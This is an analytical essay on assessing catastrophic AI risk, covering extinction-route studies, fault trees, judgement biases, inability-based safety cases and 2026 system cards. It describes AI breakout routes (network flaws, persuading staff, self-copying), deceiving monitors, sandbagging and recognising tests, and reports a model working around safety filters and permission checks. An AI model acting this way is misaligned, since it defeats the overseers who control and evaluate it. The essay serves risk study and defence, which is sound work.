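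The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought a deliberate attack could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to find another way to kill them. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and did not rule them out.

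Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Somebody would have to organise production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors.

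The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction, and that it would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it, because it would have to go on acting after society had collapsed.

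Vermeer describes each scenario as immensely challenging to carry out and says that none could happen by accident. But he thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, and he calls it "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

The word "conclusively" in the hypothesis puts the burden of proof on the scenario, so a route that remains uncertain does not refute the hypothesis. The team's findings on pathogens would also not have refuted the hypothesis that nobody can conclusively rule out extinction by AI. The study therefore gives a good account of what three routes would require, but it does not show that extinction will not happen or give a probability for it.

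Vermeer's analysis is more useful as a guide to defence. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI system, a government or a terrorist group, and even if the list of routes was incomplete. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain, but this is a judgement about benefits and risks, not a finding about the three routes.

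The four requirements would be bottlenecks if every route to extinction needed them, but the RAND team derived them from the three routes it studied. The extinction objective is the most persuasive of the four, because hunting down the last isolated communities would take deliberate effort. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophe does not require malevolence, since a badly specified objective, harmful use or careless institutions could each cause it. This is compatible with RAND's requirement, because a system could adopt extinction as a means to another goal without hostility, but it suggests that operators cannot rely on noticing hostility.

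The fourth requirement is weaker, for a reason the RAND report itself gives. The Sociable quotes its warning that a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If a volcano or an ordinary epidemic could kill the survivors centuries later, the AI system would not need to last that long. The report also expects a capable adversary to combine methods. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons struck the remaining population centres. Judging each route by whether it could kill everyone on its own therefore makes extinction look harder than it would be for an attacker who used several.

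### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected that RAND had examined the wrong sequence of events. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that conquerors seldom take power by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system might likewise need only enough force to convince people that resistance was pointless, and it could also use propaganda or hired help. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

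This sequence would make several of RAND's obstacles much easier to overcome. An AI system already in power would not have to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, because it would control the inspectors. It could also keep people alive to maintain its hardware until it had replacements for them. The Observatory adds that RAND never explained why an advanced AI system would limit itself to the three fields it examined.

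But the objection moves the difficulty to an earlier step and doesn't show that this step is easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI system would need some equivalent of that army. The occupation also ended after five years, largely because other countries were still fighting. One reader of the reply complained that it offered no concrete example of a strategy, and another defended RAND's narrow scope as a deliberate choice. Both points are fair, because the Observatory did not demonstrate that AI could take control and RAND did not study how it might.

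Extinction requires far more than breakout. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An AI agent that copies itself to outside computers has broken out without doing any of this. Even a permanent loss of human control need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay alive and prosperous but can no longer influence the long-term future. They warn that avoiding one of these outcomes does not mean avoiding the others.

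Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some estimates of the probability of "doom" include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. RAND's result does not refute those estimates. Vermeer has since worked on less extreme dangers. He co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

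### Fault trees and the reactor study

RAND assessed its routes without giving them probabilities. To estimate a probability, engineers often draw a fault tree. They begin with the accident they want to prevent, called the top event, and work backwards through its causes until they reach simple failures whose likelihood they can estimate. An OR gate joins causes when any one would be enough, and an AND gate joins them when all are necessary. Andrews and Lunt explain in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that the finished tree shows the smallest combinations of component failures that would cause the accident, and how probable or frequent the accident is.

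The earlier example of an AI system leaving its confinement is a small fault tree. An OR gate joins the two ways out, a network flaw and persuading an employee, and an AND gate joins them to finding outside computers. The calculated probability was 3.8 percent. Suppose the owners might also release the system on purpose, with an independent chance of 10 percent, and the analyst never thought of this. The correct probability is then 5.4 percent, but nothing in the tree would reveal the mistake.

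Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early estimate of the Apollo programme's chance of success was unacceptably low, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis until after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. The estimate was probably too pessimistic, since six of the seven attempted Moon landings succeeded, which suggests that analysts can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it.

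The most famous use of fault trees is the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in October 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree works forwards from an initial mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The team estimated that a given reactor's core, which contains its nuclear fuel, had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in any year.

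Critics said the team might have left out important pathways to failure, which would make the estimate too low. They also worried about common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several systems meant to back one another up. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a case from 1975, when a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the core because their control cables had not been kept apart. Multiplying the five systems' separate chances of failure would not have accounted for that fire.

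The physicist John Holdren went further, arguing that nobody could support such tiny probabilities even in principle, because a serious error in the analysis was much more likely than the accident, which is again the problem of argument failure. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods as an advance but was "certain that the error bands are understated", and could not say by how much. The committee also recognised that nobody can prove a fault tree complete. Analysts can at best give reasonable assurance that whatever they have left out adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

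Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

US commercial reactors had by then run for well under 1,000 reactor-years in total, so the 1 in 20,000 figure implied a less than 5 percent chance that any core would have melted. One such unlikely accident counts against the estimate but does not refute it. The details of the accident are more informative. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the burst main pipe that had preoccupied designers, and Three Mile Island supported this. But its trees mainly covered operators who failed to do something necessary, with much less on another important route,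 in which operators misunderstood what was happening and actively made it worse.

According to NASA, the nuclear industry began to use this kind of risk assessment after the accident, and in 1981 the commission issued a handbook on fault trees that became the leading guide. This was reasonable, because an incomplete analysis that draws attention to small leaks is better than none. The accident did less to settle the argument about nuclear safety. Slovic and colleagues observed that some people took it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as confirmation that the containment systems were reliable. People can read the AI break-ins of 2026 in the same two ways.

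Several researchers now want to apply these methods to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses fault and event trees to describe how a failure could happen, then assigns a probability to each step to estimate, for instance, the chance of a particular failure in a year. The methods are harder to apply to AI than to a reactor, because engineers have the reactor's drawings and records of how often its valves stick. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that experts on catastrophic AI risk often disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as their probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps pathways to six kinds of catastrophe, acknowledges that both its list of catastrophes and its pathways are incomplete.

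### The car that will not start

An analyst who knows that a list is incomplete can add an entry for "everything else" and estimate its probability, but people are bad at this. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees*, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. They showed 93 students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

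Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. The experimenters warned them that the remaining categories probably did not cover all possibilities. If the students had allowed properly for the missing branches, they would have raised "all other problems" by the share the first group gave those branches. The experimenters then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

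| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have received | Share it did receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, students who saw the full tree attributed 39 percent of failures to the three branches that the experimenters later removed. Only about 6 of those 39 percentage points moved to "other" after the removal. Nearly all the rest went to the branches that remained, so the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40 percent of the missing share to "other", while the comparable students moved 16 percent, but the mechanics still gave "other"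 less than half of what they should have. The groups of mechanics were small, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. The claim that every route to AI breakout will fail is about the total risk, so a reader who sees a short list of routes may underestimate that risk, even if every entry is accurate.

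The participants had a partial excuse. Someone who is given a diagram of car trouble can reasonably assume that it includes the main causes, and wouldn't expect it to leave out the battery. Readers of a report from a respected research institute are likely to make the same assumption. The experiment also compared one group's judgements with another's, not with repair records, so it shows that the judgements were inconsistent but doesn't measure how accurate they were.

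There is reason to expect people to do worse with AI. Everyone in the experiment had heard of car batteries, yet many neglected them when the tree had no battery branch. An analyst trying to allow for breakout routes that nobody has conceived of has no such memories to draw on. The students and mechanics gave "other" roughly a third to a half of its proper share, but nobody knows whether AI experts would fall short by more or less, so the experiment does not supply a correction factor.

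### How a longer list can inflate the danger

The same experiment also showed a bias in the opposite direction. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein presented a set of car problems as two branches instead of one, people judged that those problems caused about 30 percent more failures. An author who divides cyberattacks into attacks on banks, hospitals and power stations could therefore make them seem more likely without any new evidence.

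In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with support theory. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When people compare a description A with an alternative B, they judge:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

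Describing A in parts tends to increase its support, because each part reminds people of something that the general description did not. Suppose that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 8. The judged probability is 20 percent. If someone replaces the first description with a cyberattack, an engineered disease and "any other AI catastrophe", and these have supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the total support rises to 4 and the probability to 33 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

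In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58 percent of deaths in the United States came from natural causes. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent. In 1995 Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect in doctors. They described a case of abdominal pain and asked how likely two diagnoses and "none of the above" were. The doctors gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" together received 69 percent.

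Support theory also explains the car experiment. People judge a possibility to be more likely when it is named than when it is included in "other". The same reader might therefore underestimate the danger after reading a list of three breakout routes and overestimate it after reading a list of thirty.

People who list risks in order to reassure the public can alarm it instead. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a plan to bury nuclear waste in a salt bed by explaining why each way that radioactivity might escape is improbable. The audience may leave thinking that they had no idea so many things could go wrong. Something similar happened to the genetic engineers of the 1970s, who publicised remote risks from their own research. They soon regretted it, as speculation spread and the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

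Later experiments showed that describing an event in parts can also lower its judged probability. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", apparently because the unusual examples drew their attention away from heart disease and cancer. In 2011, Joseph Redden and Shane Frederick found that even typical examples could lower an estimate, and suggested that a more complicated description can make an event seem less likely. In the car experiment, splitting a branch in two raised its share, but adding more detail beneath the existing branches had only small effects.

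The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the list is written. A list that starts with hostile nanotechnology might make readers more sceptical of AI risk than a plain statement would, while one that starts with stolen passwords might make them less sceptical. An analyst can check for this bias by asking one group to estimate the total probability directly and another to estimate the probability of each route. A large gap between the answers shows that wording is affecting the result, but not which answer is closer to the truth.

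### Estimating what the list has missed

Sometimes a record of past events can replace guesswork about what is missing. Alan Turing worked out a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded before. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, n₁, by the total number of observations, N:

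P(next is a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose that a register contains 20 incidents in which AI systems exceeded their limits. One kind of incident has happened five times, another four times, another three times and another twice. The other six incidents are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 6/20, or 30 percent. (The register and its figures are invented for the example.)

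The reasoning behind the rule can be seen by removing each incident from the register in turn and asking whether the other 19 would have prepared anyone for it. They would have for any of the five incidents of the same kind, but an incident that is the only one of its kind would have come as a surprise. Six of the 20 would have been surprises, so the next incident should be a surprise about 30% of the time.

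With so few incidents, the estimate is rough and could easily be off by 10 or 15 percentage points in either direction. It also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. It falls to zero if they put the six odd ones into one "miscellaneous" category, because no kind has then appeared exactly once, and it rises to 100 percent if they treat every incident as unique. Whoever keeps the register should therefore fix the categories before applying the rule, and choose ones that matter for defence, for example by grouping incidents that the same safeguard would have stopped.

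Engineers can apply the same idea to a single AI system. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it from situations that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. If those situations make up a large share of the system's actual use, its good results on familiar cases are less reassuring.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states in its review of the method that the rule assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, which here means that the chance of each kind of incident stays the same and one incident does not influence the next. AI incidents do not meet these conditions. New models have new abilities, so the next incident may come from a system quite unlike those in the register, and an estimate based on old incidents may be much too low. Developers also fix the weaknesses behind common incidents, so new kinds make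 up a larger share of the rest. If people report strange incidents more readily than routine ones, however, the register will contain too many kinds that appear only once, and the estimate will be too high.

A correct figure of 30 percent would mean that about three in ten of the next incidents would be of an unfamiliar kind. Most of those might be trivial, so the figure would not be the probability of a serious breakout. The rule is most reliable when engineers test one unchanged system many times under the same conditions, and least reliable when an attacker studies the register and tries something that is not in it.

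## Tests of AI models and what a failed attempt shows

Before releasing a new model, the large AI companies test it on tasks related to a feared harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning the production of a virus. If the model does badly enough, they conclude that it lacks the skill to cause that harm. This reasoning is called an inability argument, and it can form part of a safety case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) says that developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their models could not cause a catastrophe.

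The argument is attractive because it is broad. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains that it is meant to hold even if the developer removed every restriction and let anyone download the model. If every route to a harm requires a certain skill that the model lacks, the model cannot cause that harm by escaping or by helping a criminal.

### From a feared harm to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. The developer first chooses a threat, such as a model that discovers unknown flaws in software, and breaks it down into the skills it would require. For each skill, the developer picks a proxy task, a stand-in that is feasible to run and easy to grade. A common choice is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle where the solver must break into a small practice system and find hidden text. Harder versions use a simulated network that takes many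 steps to get through. The developer sets a threshold score for each task. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer infers that it lacks the skills and therefore cannot carry out the threat.

*Safety Cases* requires more than failure on proxy tasks to show that a model is incapable. The model must still fail after extra training on those tasks, and there must be evidence that such training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable while people use and modify it.

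The list of strategies comes from a red team, a group of people who try to think like attackers. They have to be about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems they are imitating. If an attacker thinks of a strategy that the red team missed, and it depends on a different skill, the developer may not have tested for that skill.

### Where the argument can break

A test that stands in for a real task can be easier than the task in some ways and harder in others. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and one test asks a model to design fragments that would get past this screening and assemble into a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model met all five grading criteria for only 1 of 10 viruses. But the automatic grader can reject designs that might work and accept others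 that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic doubts that the scores are a meaningful guide to biological success and intends to drop the test.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests measuring how well performance on safe tasks predicts performance on similar ones before extending the results to less similar tasks. It gives an R² of 0.25 as an example of a minimum standard, which would leave three quarters of the variation in the other results unexplained. For the worst harms, nobody can ethically run the final comparison between the safe task and the real harm.

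Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes test results as a lower bound, because different prompts, more training, longer runs or better supporting software might produce abilities the testers never saw. Claude, for example, found its improved attack on the weakened cipher only after repeated urging. A model can also fail a test by refusing a dangerous request. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

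Scores can overstate a model's skill as well as understate it. ChatGPT agent could browse the web, so it might look up an answer that the testers wanted it to work out. OpenAI calls this contamination.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to deal with. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, more tests of the same kind may only produce more misleading results. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. This is some evidence that the model did not sandbag, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch a model that was good at concealment.

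A test covers a model together with the tools it had at the time. ChatGPT agent combined web research, browser control and a terminal for running code. OpenAI already had separate products for research and browsing, but testing each one could not establish what the combination could do.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous skill, and has a test that would reveal the skill 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the skill. The test would reveal it in 160 of them and miss it in 40. If the test gives no false alarms, the other 800 models also come through clean. That makes 840 clean results, of which 40 are wrong:

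P(skill | clean result) = 40 / 840 ≈ 4.8 percent

So a clean result cuts the probability to about a quarter of what it was. The same calculation applies to failed attacks on a cipher. If the model is much more capable than its predecessors and the developer starts with a probability of 50 percent, the same test lowers it to 17 percent.

A second test with an independent 80 percent chance of revealing the skill would lower the 4.8 percent probability to about 1 percent. But it would add nothing if it missed the same models as the first, just as a repeated search for flaws in a cipher adds nothing if it misses the same flaws.

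The 80 percent is the hardest number to defend. A hospital can estimate how often a scan misses tumours because surgeons and pathologists eventually find out which patients had one. AI developers have no large collection of models known to have a dangerous skill, so they have to rely on judgment to estimate how often their tests would miss it. The 4.8 percent is only the chance that the skill exists. Harm would also require someone or something to have the opportunity to use the skill, use it, and succeed.

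For some questions the testers run a model many times and count how often it does something forbidden. If the chance of this in each run is p, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the rule of three:

95 percent upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the result is also compatible with 300 events a day in a system that performs a million tasks daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs.

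Real models sometimes misbehave so rarely that a test can miss it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other AI agents with permission checks switched off. In these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, a test of 10,000 runs would have a 37 percent chance of finding no cases.

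The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble actual use. Asking one question 10,000 times reveals very little about other questions. The bound also does not apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

Because tests leave doubt, a company has to decide what to do with a model that might be dangerous. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

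In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, though it had not determined that the model needed them. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but Opus 4 did clearly better in the relevant tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them. The safeguards included filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop people stealing the model. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, so it was still relying on an inability argument for more extreme dangers.

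OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do so. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave Fortune (2025) the same explanation. The extra safeguards included expert review of suspicious requests. OpenAI then gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same precautionary rating, and by August 2026 it was treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity too.

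These decisions show that the companies could no longer argue convincingly that their models were unable to help. They don't show that a novice with one of these models could make a weapon.

In one case the doubt was soon resolved. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level, in an upcoming model called Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

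By 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that OpenAI found Astra to pose a critical risk, the first model to do so. Two days later the company released it with stronger protections, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it met the threshold. The assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than four weeks. For this threat, the case for releasing Astra now had to rest on safeguards rather than a lack of capability.

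The biological question has stayed open much longer. In September 2026, sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known weapon. One likely reason is that testers can let a model attack real software in a sealed environment to see whether it gets in (although some environments turned out not to be sealed), but they can't let novices try to make a biological weapon.

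### The 2026 system cards and risk reports

The Mythos 5.1 card shows how the evidence changes as models improve. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic therefore treats the model as able to help produce known weapons.

Anthropic uses a separate, higher threshold for new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold, "with some uncertainty", and relied heavily on human judgement to decide. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights from a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2.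 Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had the experts. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. This suggests the model can make up for much of a person's missing expertise, which is close to what the higher threshold describes.

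Anthropic bases its case that the model is below the threshold on mistakes that reviewers noticed. The model rarely came up with new ideas, and it presented guesses as figures and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. This is a sensible reason to doubt that the model can replace a specialist. But there were few experts and teams, and the three chemists disagreed too widely to support a precise estimate.

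Some tests have become too easy to be informative. Anthropic called one test of influence campaigns inconclusive because the model scored so highly and the people it tried to influence were simulated. Anthropic also rates the risk from automated research as low. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's risk report, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

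In September Anthropic gave two other reasons for thinking that Mythos 5.1 stays below its automated-research threshold. AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with the low rating. METR (2026) had also reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the public version.

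On 24 July Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5, partly because it had given an earlier model, Fable 5, the same rating and saw nothing new to worry about. Three weeks later, its August risk report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The September card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, so incidents, rather than test results, changed Anthropic's view. Comparing each model with the last saves work, but if the first judgement was too optimistic, the later ones will repeat the error.

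The August report also disclosed a failure that no test of a model's abilities would have found. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, in The Next Web, reports that filters introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months, and it later revised its assessment of this risk. Developers rely on safeguards when they can't show that a model is incapable of causing harm, so someone has to check that the safeguards are running. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists the risks the August report covers as autonomy, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks are not among its core threats, so its ratings don't give an estimate of the total danger.

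### Grading the evidence for loss of control

The company documents mostly concern one developer's models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, instead examines 19 published studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the reviewers scored each study on three questions:

- Does the test really measure the property, or could something else, such as memorised answers, explain the result?
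- Does it cover the whole property or only a part?
- Would the finding carry over to real use?

The reviewers gave scores of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study received even one "insufficient", they labelled its evidence "speculative". Otherwise, they rated the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the study's result, if most scores were "proceed with caution", and "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" if most were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property and worked out how the outcome would change under stricter or more generous scoring.

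| Property | Studies | Judgement | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
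| Exploiting flaws in how it earns rewards | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Knowing about itself and its situation | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The reviewers rated no property "highly plausible" and gave no study a "reasonable" score for carrying over to real use. Many of the deception experiments gave models strong instructions or placed them in artificial situations, so it is unclear whether the models would deceive anyone unprompted. One of the two self-copying studies found evidence that models could copy themselves. The other tested the component skills and found that models fell short.

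The review's label "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence for loss of control, not its probability, and the review explicitly rejects reading it as a finding that loss of control is unlikely. The weakness "reflects the immaturity of evaluation science". A serious danger and a slight one would get the same label if researchers had studied both badly. For the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test realistic enough to justify a stronger label.

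The review may overstate the evidence for danger, because it favoured influential studies and striking results attract more attention than null ones. It also covers models only up to mid-2025, so it may understate what current ones can do. This matters most for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which it would need to recognise a test. The evidence against situational awareness comes from models that are now well over a year old. The judges were also not fully independent of one another, because all of them had access to AI-generated critiques of the studies.

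### A safety case with its objections attached

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which builds robots that work alongside people and wants Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The safety case has to show that the chance of the coding agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

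Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance among the possible causes: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions. These add up to 1 in 10,000, which is a valid upper limit if every possible harm has one of these three causes.

For scheming, one branch of the case borrows an inability argument from Google DeepMind, which made the model. It holds that an AI agent would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation to cause serious harm, and that Gemini 2.5 does not have both. Barrett and colleagues list eleven objections to this branch, and none of them is fully resolved. Among them are these:

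- The agent might cause harm in ways that need no stealth, or use strategies that no human would.
- The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real use, and the human scores for comparison were erratic.
- The model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.
- The evidence on stealth and the evidence on awareness come from the same testing method, so one flaw could undermine both.
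- Tools, memory and accumulated information might give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked.

DeepMind's claim also concerned use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, and much larger harms than RobotCorp could tolerate. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the branch should be removed from future versions, and that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable models. They caution that an open objection shows where more evidence or argument is needed, but does not prove that the whole case will fail. The rest of the case relies on other safeguards, which they had not yet built or tested.

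Another open objection is that nobody derived the 1-in-10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone should be of meeting it. Under the rule of three, showing from experience alone that the target had been met would take 30,000 three-month deployments, or 7,500 years of operation, without any unacceptable harm. The target is also less strict than it looks, because if 1,000 companies each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, there would be a 9.5 percent chance that at least one of them suffered such harm within three months.

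The exercise tried out a method using a fictional company and very little real evidence, so it can't show how safe Gemini 2.5 is. It is useful because it includes assumptions that would be left out of a shorter inability argument, so anyone can check them.

### The case for relying on tests

Defenders of testing can accept all these objections and still point out that the tests are informative. In the earlier example, a clean result on one imperfect test reduced the chance of a dangerous skill from 20 percent to 4.8 percent. The reduction should be larger when a model fails by a wide margin, because a model that cannot solve beginners' puzzles after extra training and many attempts is very unlikely to be an expert hacker. If the test had a 99 percent chance of revealing the skill, a clean result would reduce the chance from 20 percent to 0.25 percent.

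Limiting the claim to one model and a short period also removes much of the uncertainty. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can decide which tools it gets, retest it after any change to them, and withdraw it if someone discovers a new ability. RobotCorp's case, for example, covers three months, and any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions requires new checks before the agent regains the right to add code. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download gives up most of this control.

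If an older model has been in use without causing a disaster, that is some reassurance about a successor with similar abilities, though less about a much more capable one. The biologists who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model's help as equal to or below the older one's.

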